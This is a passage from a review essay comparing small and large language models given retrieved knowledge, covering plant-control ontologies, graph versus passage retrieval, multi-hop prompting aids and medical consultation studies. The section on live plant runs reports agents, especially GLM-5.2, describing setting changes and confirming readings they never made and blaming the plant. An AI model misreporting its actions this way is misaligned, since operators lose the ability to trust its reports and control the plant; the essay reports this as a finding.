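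A search step can easily miss relevant knowledge, as in O'Hare's system, which matches the words of a question against the titles of concepts. When O'Hare rephrased the questions in other vocabulary, the share of expected names in the supplied text fell from 0.964 to 0.328. A backup search was meant to run when the word matching found nothing, but it would have run for only 2 of 506 questions, because the matching nearly always found something, even if it was the wrong thing.

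### Lessons left in the journal

A plant's staff record most of what they learn in an operating journal, which soon becomes too long to fit in a prompt. At this plant, the journal and related documents total about 1.5 million characters. Joo and Kim gave the models a tool to search these documents, but the models used it in 4 of 80 diagnosis trials, and two of the four models never used it.

They then tested whether the models would use a lesson if it reached them another way. For each of the four incidents, they supplied what the operators had learned in one of three forms: a note in the ontology text, the original journal entry pasted into the prompt, or the same entry left in the searchable journal. The average scores over the four tasks were 0.72 with the note, 0.77 with the pasted entry and 0.55 with the entry left in the journal.

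In one incident, the drying unit began to oscillate, and the operators recovered it by switching it from automatic to manual control. The models earned full points for naming that recovery when the lesson was in the ontology, but only 41% when it was only in the journal. In the two tasks where the ontology had contained the lesson from the start, the models searched the journal in 4 of 24 trials. The search returned the decisive sentence in 3 of those, all with GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 also opened the journal entry directly in three trials, and its score barely changed.

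The pasted entry has an unfair advantage because Joo and Kim already knew which one applied, while an operator facing a new fault does not. One solution is for someone to write each lesson into the ontology when it is learned, which keeps the text short (all 24 notes fit in the 45,000 characters). Another is for a program to search the journal for every question and paste in the results, as ordinary retrieval systems do, so that retrieval doesn't depend on whether the model calls a search tool.

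### Live runs on the plant

Joo and Kim then let agents change settings on the running plant, with every command passing through the fixed safety layer. One task was to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber into a three-degree band, and the other was to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C. Each run allowed changes to only one setting, which the agent had to identify from the commands the layer refused.

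The agents reached the target in 12 of 14 runs, including all eight dew-point runs, where they took 15 to 21 minutes. Both failures were temperature runs that started with an unusually warm chamber, so the target may have been unreachable. The safety layer blocked 25 of the 61 commands it received, 15 of them because they named a setting that was not allowed in that run.

The agents' accounts of their own actions were much less reliable. In at least four runs, they reported setting changes that they had not made. In one, GLM-5.2 issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while describing five changes, four of them with a confirming reading. When it detected that the setting had not moved, it attributed this to the plant. Depending on the run, 24% to 68% of GLM-5.2's factual claims had no support in the evidence from that turn, compared with 4% to 19% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

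GLM-5.2 did most of the live runs and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest. Neither is a small model, so an operator can't infer from the 12 successes how a 9B model would behave with write access. A model 80 times the 9B model's size invented actions, and I see no reason in these results to expect the smaller one to do better.

### When a graph beats plain passages

An ontology written by experts for one plant is an unusually good source. Most organisations would have to extract a graph from their documents or search the documents as plain passages. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to use Graphs in RAG*, compared these two approaches on clinical guidelines for cancer and on little-known novels from before the twentieth century. They tested both OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the open-weight Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives accuracy on the novels, first for simple facts and then for questions that chain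 several facts together.

| Index | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain passages, reordered | 60.9 / 42.9 | 46.7 / 42.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 60.1 / 53.4 | 54.8 / 50.5 |
| Fast-GraphRAG | 57.0 / 48.6 | 60.1 / 53.8 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local search | 49.3 / 50.9 | 39.9 / 46.1 |

With GPT-4o-mini, plain passages did as well as any graph on simple facts, but the graphs led on chained questions. With the 14B model, the two better graph systems led on both. This is encouraging for small models, but the benefit depends on the graph system. HippoRAG 2 sent GPT-4o-mini about 1,000 tokens per question, hardly more than plain retrieval. Microsoft's local search sent nearly 39,000, and it had the worst scores in the table on simple facts with either model.

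The benchmark probably favours graphs somewhat. Xiang and colleagues had a model extract a knowledge graph from the novels and then wrote the questions from chains of its triples, so the harder questions are built on the kind of chains that graph search follows well.

In *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?*, Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026) found the same division on existing question sets. They gave 7B and 32B models a tool to search either plain passages, using dense retrieval, or a graph index, and counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer.

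| Model and index | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, plain passages | 33.8 | 12.6 | 38.2 | 25.8 |
| 7B, best graph | 42.8 | 32.4 | 38.3 | 28.0 |
| 32B, plain passages | 40.9 | 19.0 | 51.8 | 36.2 |
| 32B, best graph | 47.0 | 42.4 | 50.5 | 36.7 |

On the two multi-hop sets, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the 7B model with a graph scored higher than the 32B model with plain passages. On the two sets of mostly single-fact questions, the graph added almost nothing and the larger model was well ahead. When both models used the same kind of index, the 32B model scored higher on every set. Fan and colleagues report that the advantage of graphs shrinks as models grow, from an average of 7.8 points at 7B to 7.2 at 32B. But the change is very small, and on MuSiQue the advantage grew.

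A company should expect a smaller lead for the graph than these results show, for two reasons. GPT-4o-mini rather than a local model built the graphs, and the plain passages came from dense retrieval alone. On the simulated company's documents, HippoRAG 2 also beat dense retrieval but lost to BM25.

*A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) tested the question at a scientific facility. The full system with a graph found 70.3% of the essential information, more than any other system tested, but its lead was not statistically significant. The benefit seemed concentrated in questions about causes, chains of facts and troubleshooting. The paper advises similar organisations to improve the reordering of search results first.

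### What the model already knows

In *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) argue that the benefit of an ontology depends on how well a model's training covered the subject. They set 50 business tasks in five fields, including Vietnamese banking and Vietnamese insurance, whose local rules rarely appear in training text. The model was given no added knowledge, about 2,000 tokens of plain paragraphs from the ontology's source documents, or the ontology itself in a structured layout of about 3,000 tokens. These are the average scores for Claude Sonnet 4.

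| Field | Nothing added | Plain paragraphs | Structured ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial technology | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Insurance | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Healthcare | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Vietnamese banking | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Vietnamese insurance | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The structured ontology raised scores by 0.28 to 0.29 in the Vietnamese fields and by an average of 0.12 in the others. Tuan and Sanyal found the same pattern with Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 4 26B. The ontology lowered scores on some familiar topics. On one task about the security standard for card payments, the score fell from 1.00 with nothing added to 0.42 with the ontology.

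Tuan and Sanyal's explanation is that the added material displaces what the model already knew. The middle column suggests that this is only part of the reason. Plain paragraphs on the same subjects left the card-payment score at 1.00, and they raised scores by an average of 0.21 in the three well-covered fields, compared with about 0.29 in the Vietnamese ones. Training coverage still makes a difference with plain text, but a much smaller one than with the structured layout. A good part of the contrast they report comes from the structured layout doing worse than plain text on subjects the model knew.

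The answer key also came from the ontology's source documents, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded all the answers, including its own. None of the three models is small by total parameter count, although Gemma 4 26B uses only about 4 billion of its parameters at a time.

Training coverage is K in the accounting formula, the share of questions a model can answer without retrieval. It explains the plant study's results fairly well. No model had seen this plant's quirks in training, so the text was about equally new to all of them, and the 9B and 750B models gained about the same. A small model knows fewer public facts to begin with, so it has more to gain from retrieving them, as *To Memorize or to Retrieve* found on most of its benchmarks. Coverage does not explain why GLM-5.2 was already ahead without the text. That lead probably reflects better reasoning from tag names and readings, which the text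 did not replace.

### Does the form of supply explain the conflicting results?

Joo and Kim suggest that studies disagree about small models partly because they supply the knowledge in different ways, since the ones that found no benefit, such as Pandey's, used retrieved passages. This explanation is doubtful for Pandey's result, because those passages were also text in the prompt and the model did not have to call a tool to get them. The bigger difference is that the plant text contained full answers to several tasks, while many of Pandey's passages probably contained only a matching word.

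The suggestion holds up better if it is about who decides when to search. In tests by Fan and colleagues, a 7B model given the results of one graph search scored 46.7 on HotpotQA and 48.0 on MuSiQue. When the model chose when to search, the scores fell to 42.8 and 32.4. When a program split the question into parts and searched for each, they rose to 58.6 and 55.3. Each score comes from the best of five indexes, so the setups may not have used the same one, but that is unlikely to explain a drop of more than 15 points on MuSiQue.

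The opposite seems to hold for stronger models. *AgenticRAG* (2026) tested cloud models on company documents and reports that a single search put the right document first for 8% of questions, while letting the model search repeatedly raised this to 43% with GPT-5-mini and 50% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, found that scores depended strongly on the program that runs the agent and on how it passes back search results, even with identical data. The 9B model's 0.407 with query tools therefore partly reflects the tools Joo and Kim wrote. Training can also change such scores, as the 4B model trained to search Freebase showed.

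Differences in the baseline can also produce conflicting results. When given no facts, Canedo's models scored 0.299 if they were free to use their own knowledge and 0.035 if the prompt told them to use only the supplied facts. An early version of the experiment used the strict instruction with the graph but let the models use their own knowledge without it. It appeared to show that graphs hurt on questions of three or four hops, a finding Canedo has since retracted.

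An experiment could settle this by keeping the facts fixed and changing only how the models receive them. It could use a few hundred questions with annotated supporting sentences, such as those in HotpotQA, and several sizes of model from one family. Under the same instructions, each model would answer first with the annotated sentences in the prompt, then with the results of one search that a program always runs, and then with the same search as an optional tool. The researchers would log whether the annotated sentences reached the prompt in each trial. If small models fell behind mainly when the sentences were missing, the cause would be how the facts were supplied, and a site could fix it with ordinary software. If they fell just as far behind when the sentences were present, the site would need a model that reads better.

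## Reasoning across several facts: an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model compared

Zarrinkia and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B the same retrieved text for the same questions, so any difference between the answers comes from the models and not from the search. They used 500 questions each from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. For each question, the KET-RAG index, which they had rebuilt with an 8B model, supplied about 10,000 tokens of entity descriptions, relation descriptions, community summaries and ordinary passages.

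The store held only the 10 or 20 paragraphs that the benchmarks attach to each question, so at most 10,000 paragraphs per benchmark. Searching a company's full archive would be harder.

### Errors with the answer in the prompt

The retrieved text contained the answer to 77% to 91% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. When asked for a direct answer, the 8B model got 67.0% right on HotpotQA, 23.6% on MuSiQue and 31.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The 70B model got 78.0%, 35.2% and 48.8%. Most of the 8B model's errors (84%, 73% and 80% on the three benchmarks) were on questions whose retrieved text contained the answer. Zarrinkia and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is reasoning, not retrieval.

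Those shares are probably too high, because the check, like Pandey's, tests only whether the answer string appears in the text. The 8B model's shares fall to 79% on HotpotQA, 64% on MuSiQue and 58% on 2WikiMultiHopQA under a stricter check, which requires every entity along the chain to appear in the text. Text that passes the stricter check may still not state how the entities are related.

Many of the failures were replies of "I don't know" rather than wrong answers. On MuSiQue, the 8B model gave this reply to 52.0% of the questions. Zarrinkia and colleagues tried three ways to help the models use the text, none of which requires training or a new index.

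### Writing the question as a query

One aid is a prompt instructing the model to restate the question as a short SPARQL query with at most four triple patterns. The model then fills in the unknowns one by one from the retrieved text and writes a final answer, or replies that it does not know. The prompt's example concerns Paradise Creek, a stream in Pennsylvania, and suits a question such as "Paradise Creek flows into another stream. Which river does that stream flow into?"

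| Line of the query | What the model should find |
|---|---|
| ?x name "Paradise Creek" | ?x is Paradise Creek |
| ?x tributaryOf ?y | ?y is Brodhead Creek |
| ?y tributaryOf ?answer | ?answer is the Delaware River |

Each line narrows the search for the next. Once the model has settled on Brodhead Creek, it only needs to find what that creek flows into. Zarrinkia and colleagues use the query only as a plan for reading and don't run it on a database, so the model's wording doesn't have to match the graph's. The procedure takes one model call and 100 to 200 extra tokens of output.

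They also tried a prompt that asks for sub-questions and their answers in plain English, to see whether the query form itself mattered. The table gives accuracy on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, in that order, with the full 10,000 tokens in the prompt. The last row is for a system that picks a prompt to suit each question.

| Prompt | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67.0 / 23.6 / 31.4 | 78.0 / 35.2 / 48.8 |
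| Plain sub-questions | 75.6 / 37.0 / 52.6 | 79.8 / 38.2 / 56.4 |
| Triple patterns | 70.6 / 28.8 / 45.6 | 80.2 / 43.8 / 61.0 |
| Chosen by question type | 75.0 / 33.8 / 58.4 | 82.4 / 47.0 / 66.4 |

Breaking the question down helped both models on every dataset. The 70B model did better with triple patterns, while the 8B model did 5 to 8 points better with plain sub-questions. Syntax may be part of the reason, since the 8B model wrote a well-formed query 87.4% of the time, compared with 93.4% for the 70B model. A site with an 8B model could therefore start with the plain sub-question prompt. On MuSiQue, that prompt alone raised the 8B model to 37.0%, above the 70B model's direct answers and about a point below the 70B model with the same prompt.

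With triple patterns, the 8B model's "don't know" replies on MuSiQue fell from 52.0% to 20.6% of questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.2 points. Most of the additional answers were wrong, so the share of questions with a wrong answer rose from 24% to 51%.

### Cutting 10,000 tokens to 4,000

Another aid shortens the retrieved text before the model reads it. A program does this by walking through the graph, with no model calls:

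1. It looks for names from the question among the entities in the retrieved text, using string matching. For the example above, it would start from Paradise Creek.
2. It follows relations outward for up to three hops and records the distance of each entity it reaches. Brodhead Creek is one hop away and the Delaware River is two.
3. It adds entities that appear in the same passage as one it has already reached, because the extracted graph may lack the link between them.
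4. It fills a budget of 4,000 tokens, starting with the descriptions of the nearest entities and their relations. Passages that mention those entities come next, then passages that share words with the question, and finally any community summaries.

If the program finds no starting entity, it passes on the full text.

Shortening the text helped the 8B model only when it also had a structured prompt. With triple patterns, its accuracy rose by 6.0 points on HotpotQA, 1.8 on MuSiQue and 10.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. When the model answered directly, its accuracy fell on all three. Zarrinkia and colleagues think the shortened text suits the query because the program arranges the text by distance from the question, so each line of the query can draw on one part of the text.

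With triple patterns, choosing the 4,000 tokens by similarity to the question, as dense retrieval does, gave the 8B model scores of 67.4%, 27.4% and 47.0%, compared with 76.6%, 30.6% and 55.8% for the graph walk. A fact in the middle of a chain may not resemble the question at all, which would explain the difference. The graph walk lowered the 70B model's score with triple patterns by about one point on average.

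### Routing, and the headline result

Triple patterns work well for questions that follow a chain of entities but poorly for comparisons, such as which of two films came out first. Zarrinkia and colleagues therefore have the 8B model first classify each question as a chain ("bridge"), a comparison or an inference, in a call that produces at most five tokens. Chain questions get the triple-pattern prompt, and the others get plain sub-questions. If the model replies that it does not know, the system tries the other prompt once, so a question takes at most three calls.

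| | 8B with all three aids | 70B, direct answer | 70B with routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 79.8 | 78.0 | 82.4 |
| MuSiQue | 35.6 | 35.2 | 47.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 64.8 | 48.8 | 66.4 |

The paper's main claim is that the aided 8B model matches or beats the plain 70B model on all three benchmarks. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, it leads by nine and two questions out of 500. A lead of nine would be convincing only if fewer than about 20 questions were answered correctly by just one system, and two such different systems almost certainly differ on many more. The scoring is also less precise than these margins. Llama-3.1-8B judged answers that did not match the reference by string comparison, and an audit of 102 judgements found 96.1% agreement. The 80-question lead on 2WikiMultiHopQA is far too large to be chance.

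In the last column, the 70B model uses the same prompts. The 8B model trails it by 2.6 points on HotpotQA, 11.4 on MuSiQue and 1.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, down from 11.0, 11.6 and 17.4 with direct answers. The aids closed most of the gap on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA but almost none of it on MuSiQue, which has the longest chains. Both models' scores may be slightly too high, because the routing rule is based on the type-by-type results on the same 500 questions.

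Routing was also not the best choice for the 8B model on MuSiQue. The rule favours the triple-pattern prompt because every MuSiQue question is a chain, but this model does better there with plain sub-questions. The plain prompt with the full text scored 37.0%, compared with 35.6% for the complete system.

The small model compares less well on exact match. With triple patterns and compression but no routing, the 8B model scored 50.6% on HotpotQA, 15.8% on MuSiQue and 34.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The 70B model's direct answers scored 56.6%, 18.6% and 36.8%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the 8B model was seven points ahead on accuracy but two points behind on exact match. Accuracy counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer or ends in the same word, which favours longer answers and could occasionally accept the wrong person with the right surname. Exact match tends to be too strict, although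 Zarrinkia and colleagues used a language model to shorten the 8B model's answers before scoring them.

The aided 8B model also gives more wrong answers, because it rarely declines to answer. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it was wrong on 28% of questions and said it did not know on 7%. The plain 70B model was wrong on 16% and said it did not know on 35%, which explains much of its lower accuracy there. On MuSiQue, the aided 8B model was wrong on 58% of questions. The paper gives two different abstention rates for the plain 70B model on that set, so its share of wrong answers was either 22% or 49%. The plain 70B model could still be the better system for a maintenance crew or a hospital ward, where a wrong answer may be worse than none, despite its lower accuracy.

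### The same aids on another graph system

Zarrinkia and colleagues repeated the test, without routing, on LightRAG, another system that extracts a graph and supplies descriptions of entities and relations. The 8B model with triple patterns still scored lower than the plain 70B model on all three benchmarks. It scored 66.8% against 79.8% on HotpotQA, 37.4% against 41.6% on MuSiQue, and 57.4% against 59.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

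The prompt itself still raised the 8B model's accuracy by 5 to 25 points. Compression lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.8 points for the 8B model with triple patterns, and by 10 to 17 points for the 70B model with the same prompt. Zarrinkia and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that KET-RAG separates central passages from peripheral ones, which the graph walk can use, while LightRAG's text is more uniform, so the walk discards useful parts along with the rest. A site would have to measure compression on its own retriever before relying on it.

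The fully aided 8B model's lead also depends on the retriever. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the plain 70B model scored 11 points higher with LightRAG's text than with KET-RAG's, which would cut the 8B model's lead from 16 points to 5.

### Why longer chains should favour the larger model

To answer a question of several hops, a model has to get every hop right. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound*, write the chance of success as a product:

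P(whole chain correct) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance of getting that step right, given that the earlier steps were right. If a weaker model succeeds at 80% of steps and a stronger one at 90%, the results are:

| Success per step | Two hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8² = 0.64 | 0.8⁴ = 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.9⁴ = 0.66 |

A 10-point difference in accuracy per hop becomes 17 points over two hops and 25 over four. The weaker model answers 79% as many questions correctly as the stronger one at two hops, and 62% at four.

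MuSiQue labels its questions by number of hops, so it can serve as a check. These accuracies combine the figures Zarrinkia and colleagues published for its subtypes, all measured with the full text in the prompt.

| | 2 hops (264 questions) | 3 hops (146) | 4 hops (90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, direct answer | 28.8 | 20.5 | 13.3 |
| 70B, direct answer | 39.8 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| 8B, plain sub-questions | 40.2 | 36.3 | 28.9 |
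| 70B, plain sub-questions | 41.3 | 37.0 | 31.1 |
| 8B, triple patterns | 37.5 | 19.9 | 17.8 |
| 70B, triple patterns | 49.2 | 40.4 | 33.3 |

With direct answers, the 8B model gets 72% as many questions right as the 70B model at two hops, and about 60% as many at three and four. The formula predicts a decline in this ratio. The gap in percentage points does not grow steadily, because both models succeed so rarely at each step that both scores approach zero.

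Prompting with plain sub-questions nearly removes the gap between the two models at every chain length. But the 70B model does best with triple patterns, which put it ahead of the 8B model's best result by 9 points at two hops and about 4 at three and four. On this evidence, a small model is at a disadvantage on long chains when it answers directly, but a prompt that makes it write out the intermediate answers can offset much of that. There are only 90 four-hop questions, so differences of a few points there mean little.

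*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) checked the models' reasoning by hand and found a much steeper decline. An 8B Llama model trained on the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 followed the required chain exactly on 53% of two-hop questions, 16% of three-hop questions and 9% of four-hop questions. The 70B version was much steadier. Requiring an exact match is strict, because an unnecessary detour counts as a failure even if the final answer is right. The four-hop group was probably very small, since the reported percentages (9%, 45% and 73%) are all rounded multiples of one eleventh.

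The product formula also doesn't cover cases where a small model knows both facts but fails to combine them. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three models of 1B to 1.7B answered almost every individual hop in 20 two-hop chains correctly from their own parameters. The formula would predict nearly perfect scores on the combined questions, but the models answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 correctly. They often stopped at the intermediate fact, for example answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

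Larger models aren't necessarily better at combining facts. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured how often models fail a combined question after answering each of its hops correctly, and found no improvement between the 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better. The failure rate was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for its reasoning model o4-mini. For DeepSeek's corresponding pair, it was 41% without reasoning training and 31% with it.

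A program can also make the intermediate steps explicit by asking for them one at a time, as Wan and colleagues' InfoQA system does. Given a question about a film directed by the author of *Dune*, InfoQA first asks the model who wrote *Dune*, puts the name Frank Herbert into the original question, and discards the reasoning. Each call then handles one hop with a short prompt. With Qwen3 models of 8B and 14B, InfoQA consistently beat single-pass methods. However, it makes more calls per question, and a wrong name at one step still carries errors into all the later ones.

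Training can also teach a small model to combine facts. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trains 2B, 4B and 9B models on answers composed from their own answers to the component steps. After three rounds, these models scored 11 to 17 points higher on two- to four-hop MuSiQue questions than models trained on their own direct answers.

### Handing the chain to a graph network

A system can also chain the facts outside the language model. *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding* (Kelesis, Bougiatiotis and Paliouras, 2026) tests this on CLUTRR, a set of short stories about families. Each question asks how two people in a story are related, and they may be up to ten family links apart. There are 21 possible answers, such as "niece" or "grandfather", so guessing at random would score about 5%.

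The small model has two tools. One prompts the model to extract the family relations from the story as triples. The other passes those triples to a graph network, a neural network that combines information along the links of a graph. Kelesis and colleagues trained this network on stories with chains of two to four links. The network returns the most likely relation and a confidence score, which are added to the model's prompt as a hint. They also ran versions with perfect facts and with the correct answer as the hint, to separate extraction errors from reasoning errors.

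| What the model received | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story only | 7.5 | 16.1 | 13.5 |
| Story and perfect facts | 8.2 | 20.8 | 15.6 |
| Story and the correct answer as a hint | 34.2 | 62.8 | 59.2 |
| Story and extracted facts | 6.0 | 16.6 | 1.6 |
| Story and the network's hint from extracted facts | 12.6 | 20.3 | 19.8 |
| Story, extracted facts and the network's hint | 12.4 | 20.5 | 15.0 |

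Kelesis and colleagues attribute the weak results mainly to extraction. They are right about the graph network, whose own accuracy fell from 60.7% on perfect facts to 24.9% on facts extracted by Gemma 3 4B. Extraction found about 71% of the true relations on average. If each relation independently has a 71% chance of being found, the program has the whole chain for about 50% of two-link questions and 25% of four-link questions.

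Perfect facts raised the language models' scores by less than five points, so extraction errors don't explain the models' own failures. These models could not chain the relations even when every one was listed correctly. With the story and the correct answer in the prompt, the best of them still gave a different answer more than a third of the time. Gemma 3 4B did better when perfect facts replaced the story, but it was still wrong about a quarter of the time.

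The language model therefore seems to be the wrong component for the last step. On extracted facts, the network alone scored 24.9%, higher than any of the language models that received its hint, so a program could return the network's answer directly. Kelesis and colleagues say the hint improves on the story alone by a factor of 1.5 to 2, but in their table the factor is about 1.7 for Gemma 3 1B, 1.5 for Gemma 3 4B and 1.3 for Llama.

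The prompt may also have lowered the models' scores. It allowed only a final answer in JSON, so the models could not write out intermediate relations, a step that helped Llama-3.1-8B on MuSiQue. Gemma 3 4B scored 1.6% with its own facts, well below chance, which suggests a systematic error. The facts label relations in reverse, so a link from a father to his daughter is labelled "daughter", and the model may have read them backwards.

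### An 8B model against a 32B reasoning model

*LIR3AG* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares model sizes in the Qwen3 family, which has a reasoning mode that users can switch on and off. With the mode on, a model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. The paper's own method does the reasoning before the answering model is run. After an ordinary search, a language model discards irrelevant passages, sorts the rest into the order in which the question needs them, and sets them out as "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. Qwen3-8B then answers from those steps with its reasoning mode off. The scores are F1, in percent.

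| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MultiHop-RAG | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, plain retrieval | 40.3 | 48.9 | 61.1 | 23.9 |
| 8B, plain retrieval, reasoning on | 44.5 | 60.4 | 61.3 | 37.9 |
| 32B, plain retrieval | 45.2 | 50.3 | 66.8 | 31.6 |
| 32B, plain retrieval, reasoning on | 50.1 | 63.4 | 65.4 | 41.0 |
| 8B, prepared steps from GPT-4o-mini | 52.1 | 65.3 | 67.3 | 46.4 |
| 8B, prepared steps from Qwen3-8B | – | – | 63.4 | 34.4 |

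With prepared steps, the 8B model beat the 32B reasoning model on all four sets, by about 2 points on three and 5.4 on MuSiQue. But OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had selected, ordered and written out the evidence. A site that used the method in this form would send its passages to OpenAI with every question, where OpenAI's model would do much of the reasoning.

Chen and colleagues also tested a setup that a site could run locally, in which Qwen3-8B both prepared the steps and answered from them. It scored below the 32B reasoning model on both test sets, and on MuSiQue it also scored below the same 8B model using ordinary retrieval with its reasoning mode on. When Qwen3-32B prepared the steps, the 8B model scored 63.5 and 37.1, still below the 32B model reasoning for itself. The 32B model was not tested on answering from prepared steps, so the two sizes were never compared with the same help.

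The rows for plain retrieval are more useful to a site that must keep everything local. On 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, turning on the 8B model's reasoning mode raised scores more than moving to the 32B model did. On HotpotQA both changes helped about equally, and on MultiHop-RAG only the larger model helped. With reasoning on for both, the 32B model still led by 3 to 6 points.

The model is slower in reasoning mode because it writes far more text. Chen and colleagues report that, compared with reasoning, prepared steps cut output tokens by 98% and total time by 59% on average. GPT-4o-mini prepared the steps in those measurements, so a site that also runs the preparation on its own machine may save less time.

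## Tests in medicine and other specialist fields

The benchmarks in the previous section have short reference answers, so a program can do most of the scoring. Medical advice is harder to score, because two correct answers may share few words and a fluent answer may contain a dangerous dose. Studies in medicine therefore use doctors, large language models, or both as judges.

### An 11B model advising on contrast media

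Before many CT scans, staff inject an iodine-based fluid (a contrast medium) that makes blood vessels and organs easier to see. It can damage the kidneys or set off an allergic reaction, so doctors ask a radiologist whether a patient should have it and how much. Wada, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*, tested whether a model that a hospital could run itself can answer such questions. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted 100 fictional cases, and two radiologists corrected them against current guidelines.

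The local model was Meta's Llama 3.2 with 11B parameters. It answered each case once without retrieval and once with four entries retrieved from a small plain-text store about contrast media. The study compared it with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the lighter models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These models are larger than the local one and had no retrieval.

A radiologist who did not know which model wrote each answer checked them all for hallucinations, meaning clinically wrong statements that could change a patient's treatment. Llama alone produced hallucinations in 8 of the 100 cases. Llama with retrieval produced none, and neither did the cloud models, which worked without retrieval. For a three-year-old weighing 15 kg, Llama alone gave a total dose of 5 to 10 mL, while Llama with retrieval gave 22.5 to 30 mL, or 1.5 to 2 mL per kilogram. Finding no hallucinations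 in 100 cases could still reflect a true rate of up to about 3%.

The same radiologist and three large models acting as judges each ranked the five answers to each case from best (1) to worst (5). The table gives the mean ranks.

| Model | Radiologist | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2.09 | 2.95 | 2.25 | 1.95 |
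| GPT-4o mini | 3.21 | 3.35 | 3.56 | 3.72 |
| Llama 11B with retrieval | 3.54 | 2.53 | 3.12 | 3.28 |
| Llama 11B alone | 4.80 | 4.32 | 3.78 | 4.32 |

All four judges ranked Gemini first and Llama without retrieval last, and retrieval improved Llama's rank with each of them. The three model judges placed Llama with retrieval above GPT-4o mini, while the radiologist placed it slightly below.

Wada and colleagues attribute this mainly to speed. The model judges gave points for fast replies, while the radiologist ignored speed, and Llama with retrieval took 2.6 seconds on average against 4.9 for GPT-4o mini. Speed may be the main cause, but two of the three judges ranked Claude 3.5 Haiku second even though it was the slowest model, at 7.3 seconds. Another possible cause is that the model judges compared each answer with a reference written by radiology experts. Those references probably follow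 the same guidelines as the store, so an answer that repeats a retrieved entry would match them well. Ranking the models again without the speed points would separate the two explanations. Bias towards a judge's own developer is an unlikely cause, since GPT-4o ranked GPT-4o mini fourth of five.

The speed is weak evidence of how fast Llama would run on a hospital's own machine, because the main test ran it on the hosted service GroqCloud. The search used OpenAI's embedding model, so the text of every question also went to OpenAI. Wada and colleagues also ran Llama on a workstation with a 48-gigabyte graphics card and report competitive performance on it.

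A hospital could use a simpler design that puts all of its contrast rules in the prompt, with no need to embed questions or search the store. The store has 66 entries averaging 337 characters, or about 22,000 characters in all. That is half the length of the text that the plant study put in full into a 9B model's prompt.

### Agreement with a tumour board

Hospitals usually decide cancer treatment in a meeting of specialists, called a tumour board, so many studies measure how often a model's recommendation matches the board's decision. Griewing, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-concept study of a small language model chatbot*, built a local chatbot that is based on the German breast cancer guideline and cites the guideline sections behind each recommendation. According to a 2026 review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*,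 the chatbot agreed with the board 86% of the time on 20 cases, compared with 90% for ChatGPT-4 and 83% for ChatGPT-3.5.

This again compares a small model given a plain-text guideline with public chatbots that apparently had none. Twenty cases are far too few to tell 86% from 90%, or from 83%. An even bigger problem is that the choice of cases and the scoring rule evidently moved results by much more than the four points between the small model and ChatGPT-4. In the review, ChatGPT-3.5's agreement with the board was 16%, 50%, 35% to 50%, and 83% in four breast cancer studies of 10 to 20 cases each. ChatGPT-4 agreed with the board 60% of the time in one study and 90% in another.

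ChatGPT-4 is also an old model to compare against. A September 2026 study, *Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management*, tested GPT-5.5 and found that it agreed with specialists more closely on treatments that follow from tumour biology and guidelines than on plans for surgery. This gap would probably be wider for a small model with a good guideline store. Guidelines can supply the drug for a given tumour type, but no document contains a surgeon's judgement about an individual patient, so retrieval cannot make up for what the model lacks in surgical planning.

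Small and open models are better suited to narrow decisions. Another 2026 review, *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, describes a head and neck cancer study in which Meta's open-weight Llama-3 agreed with specialists in 92% of cases on whether treatment should aim for cure or relief. It did better than ChatGPT-4o on this two-option question.

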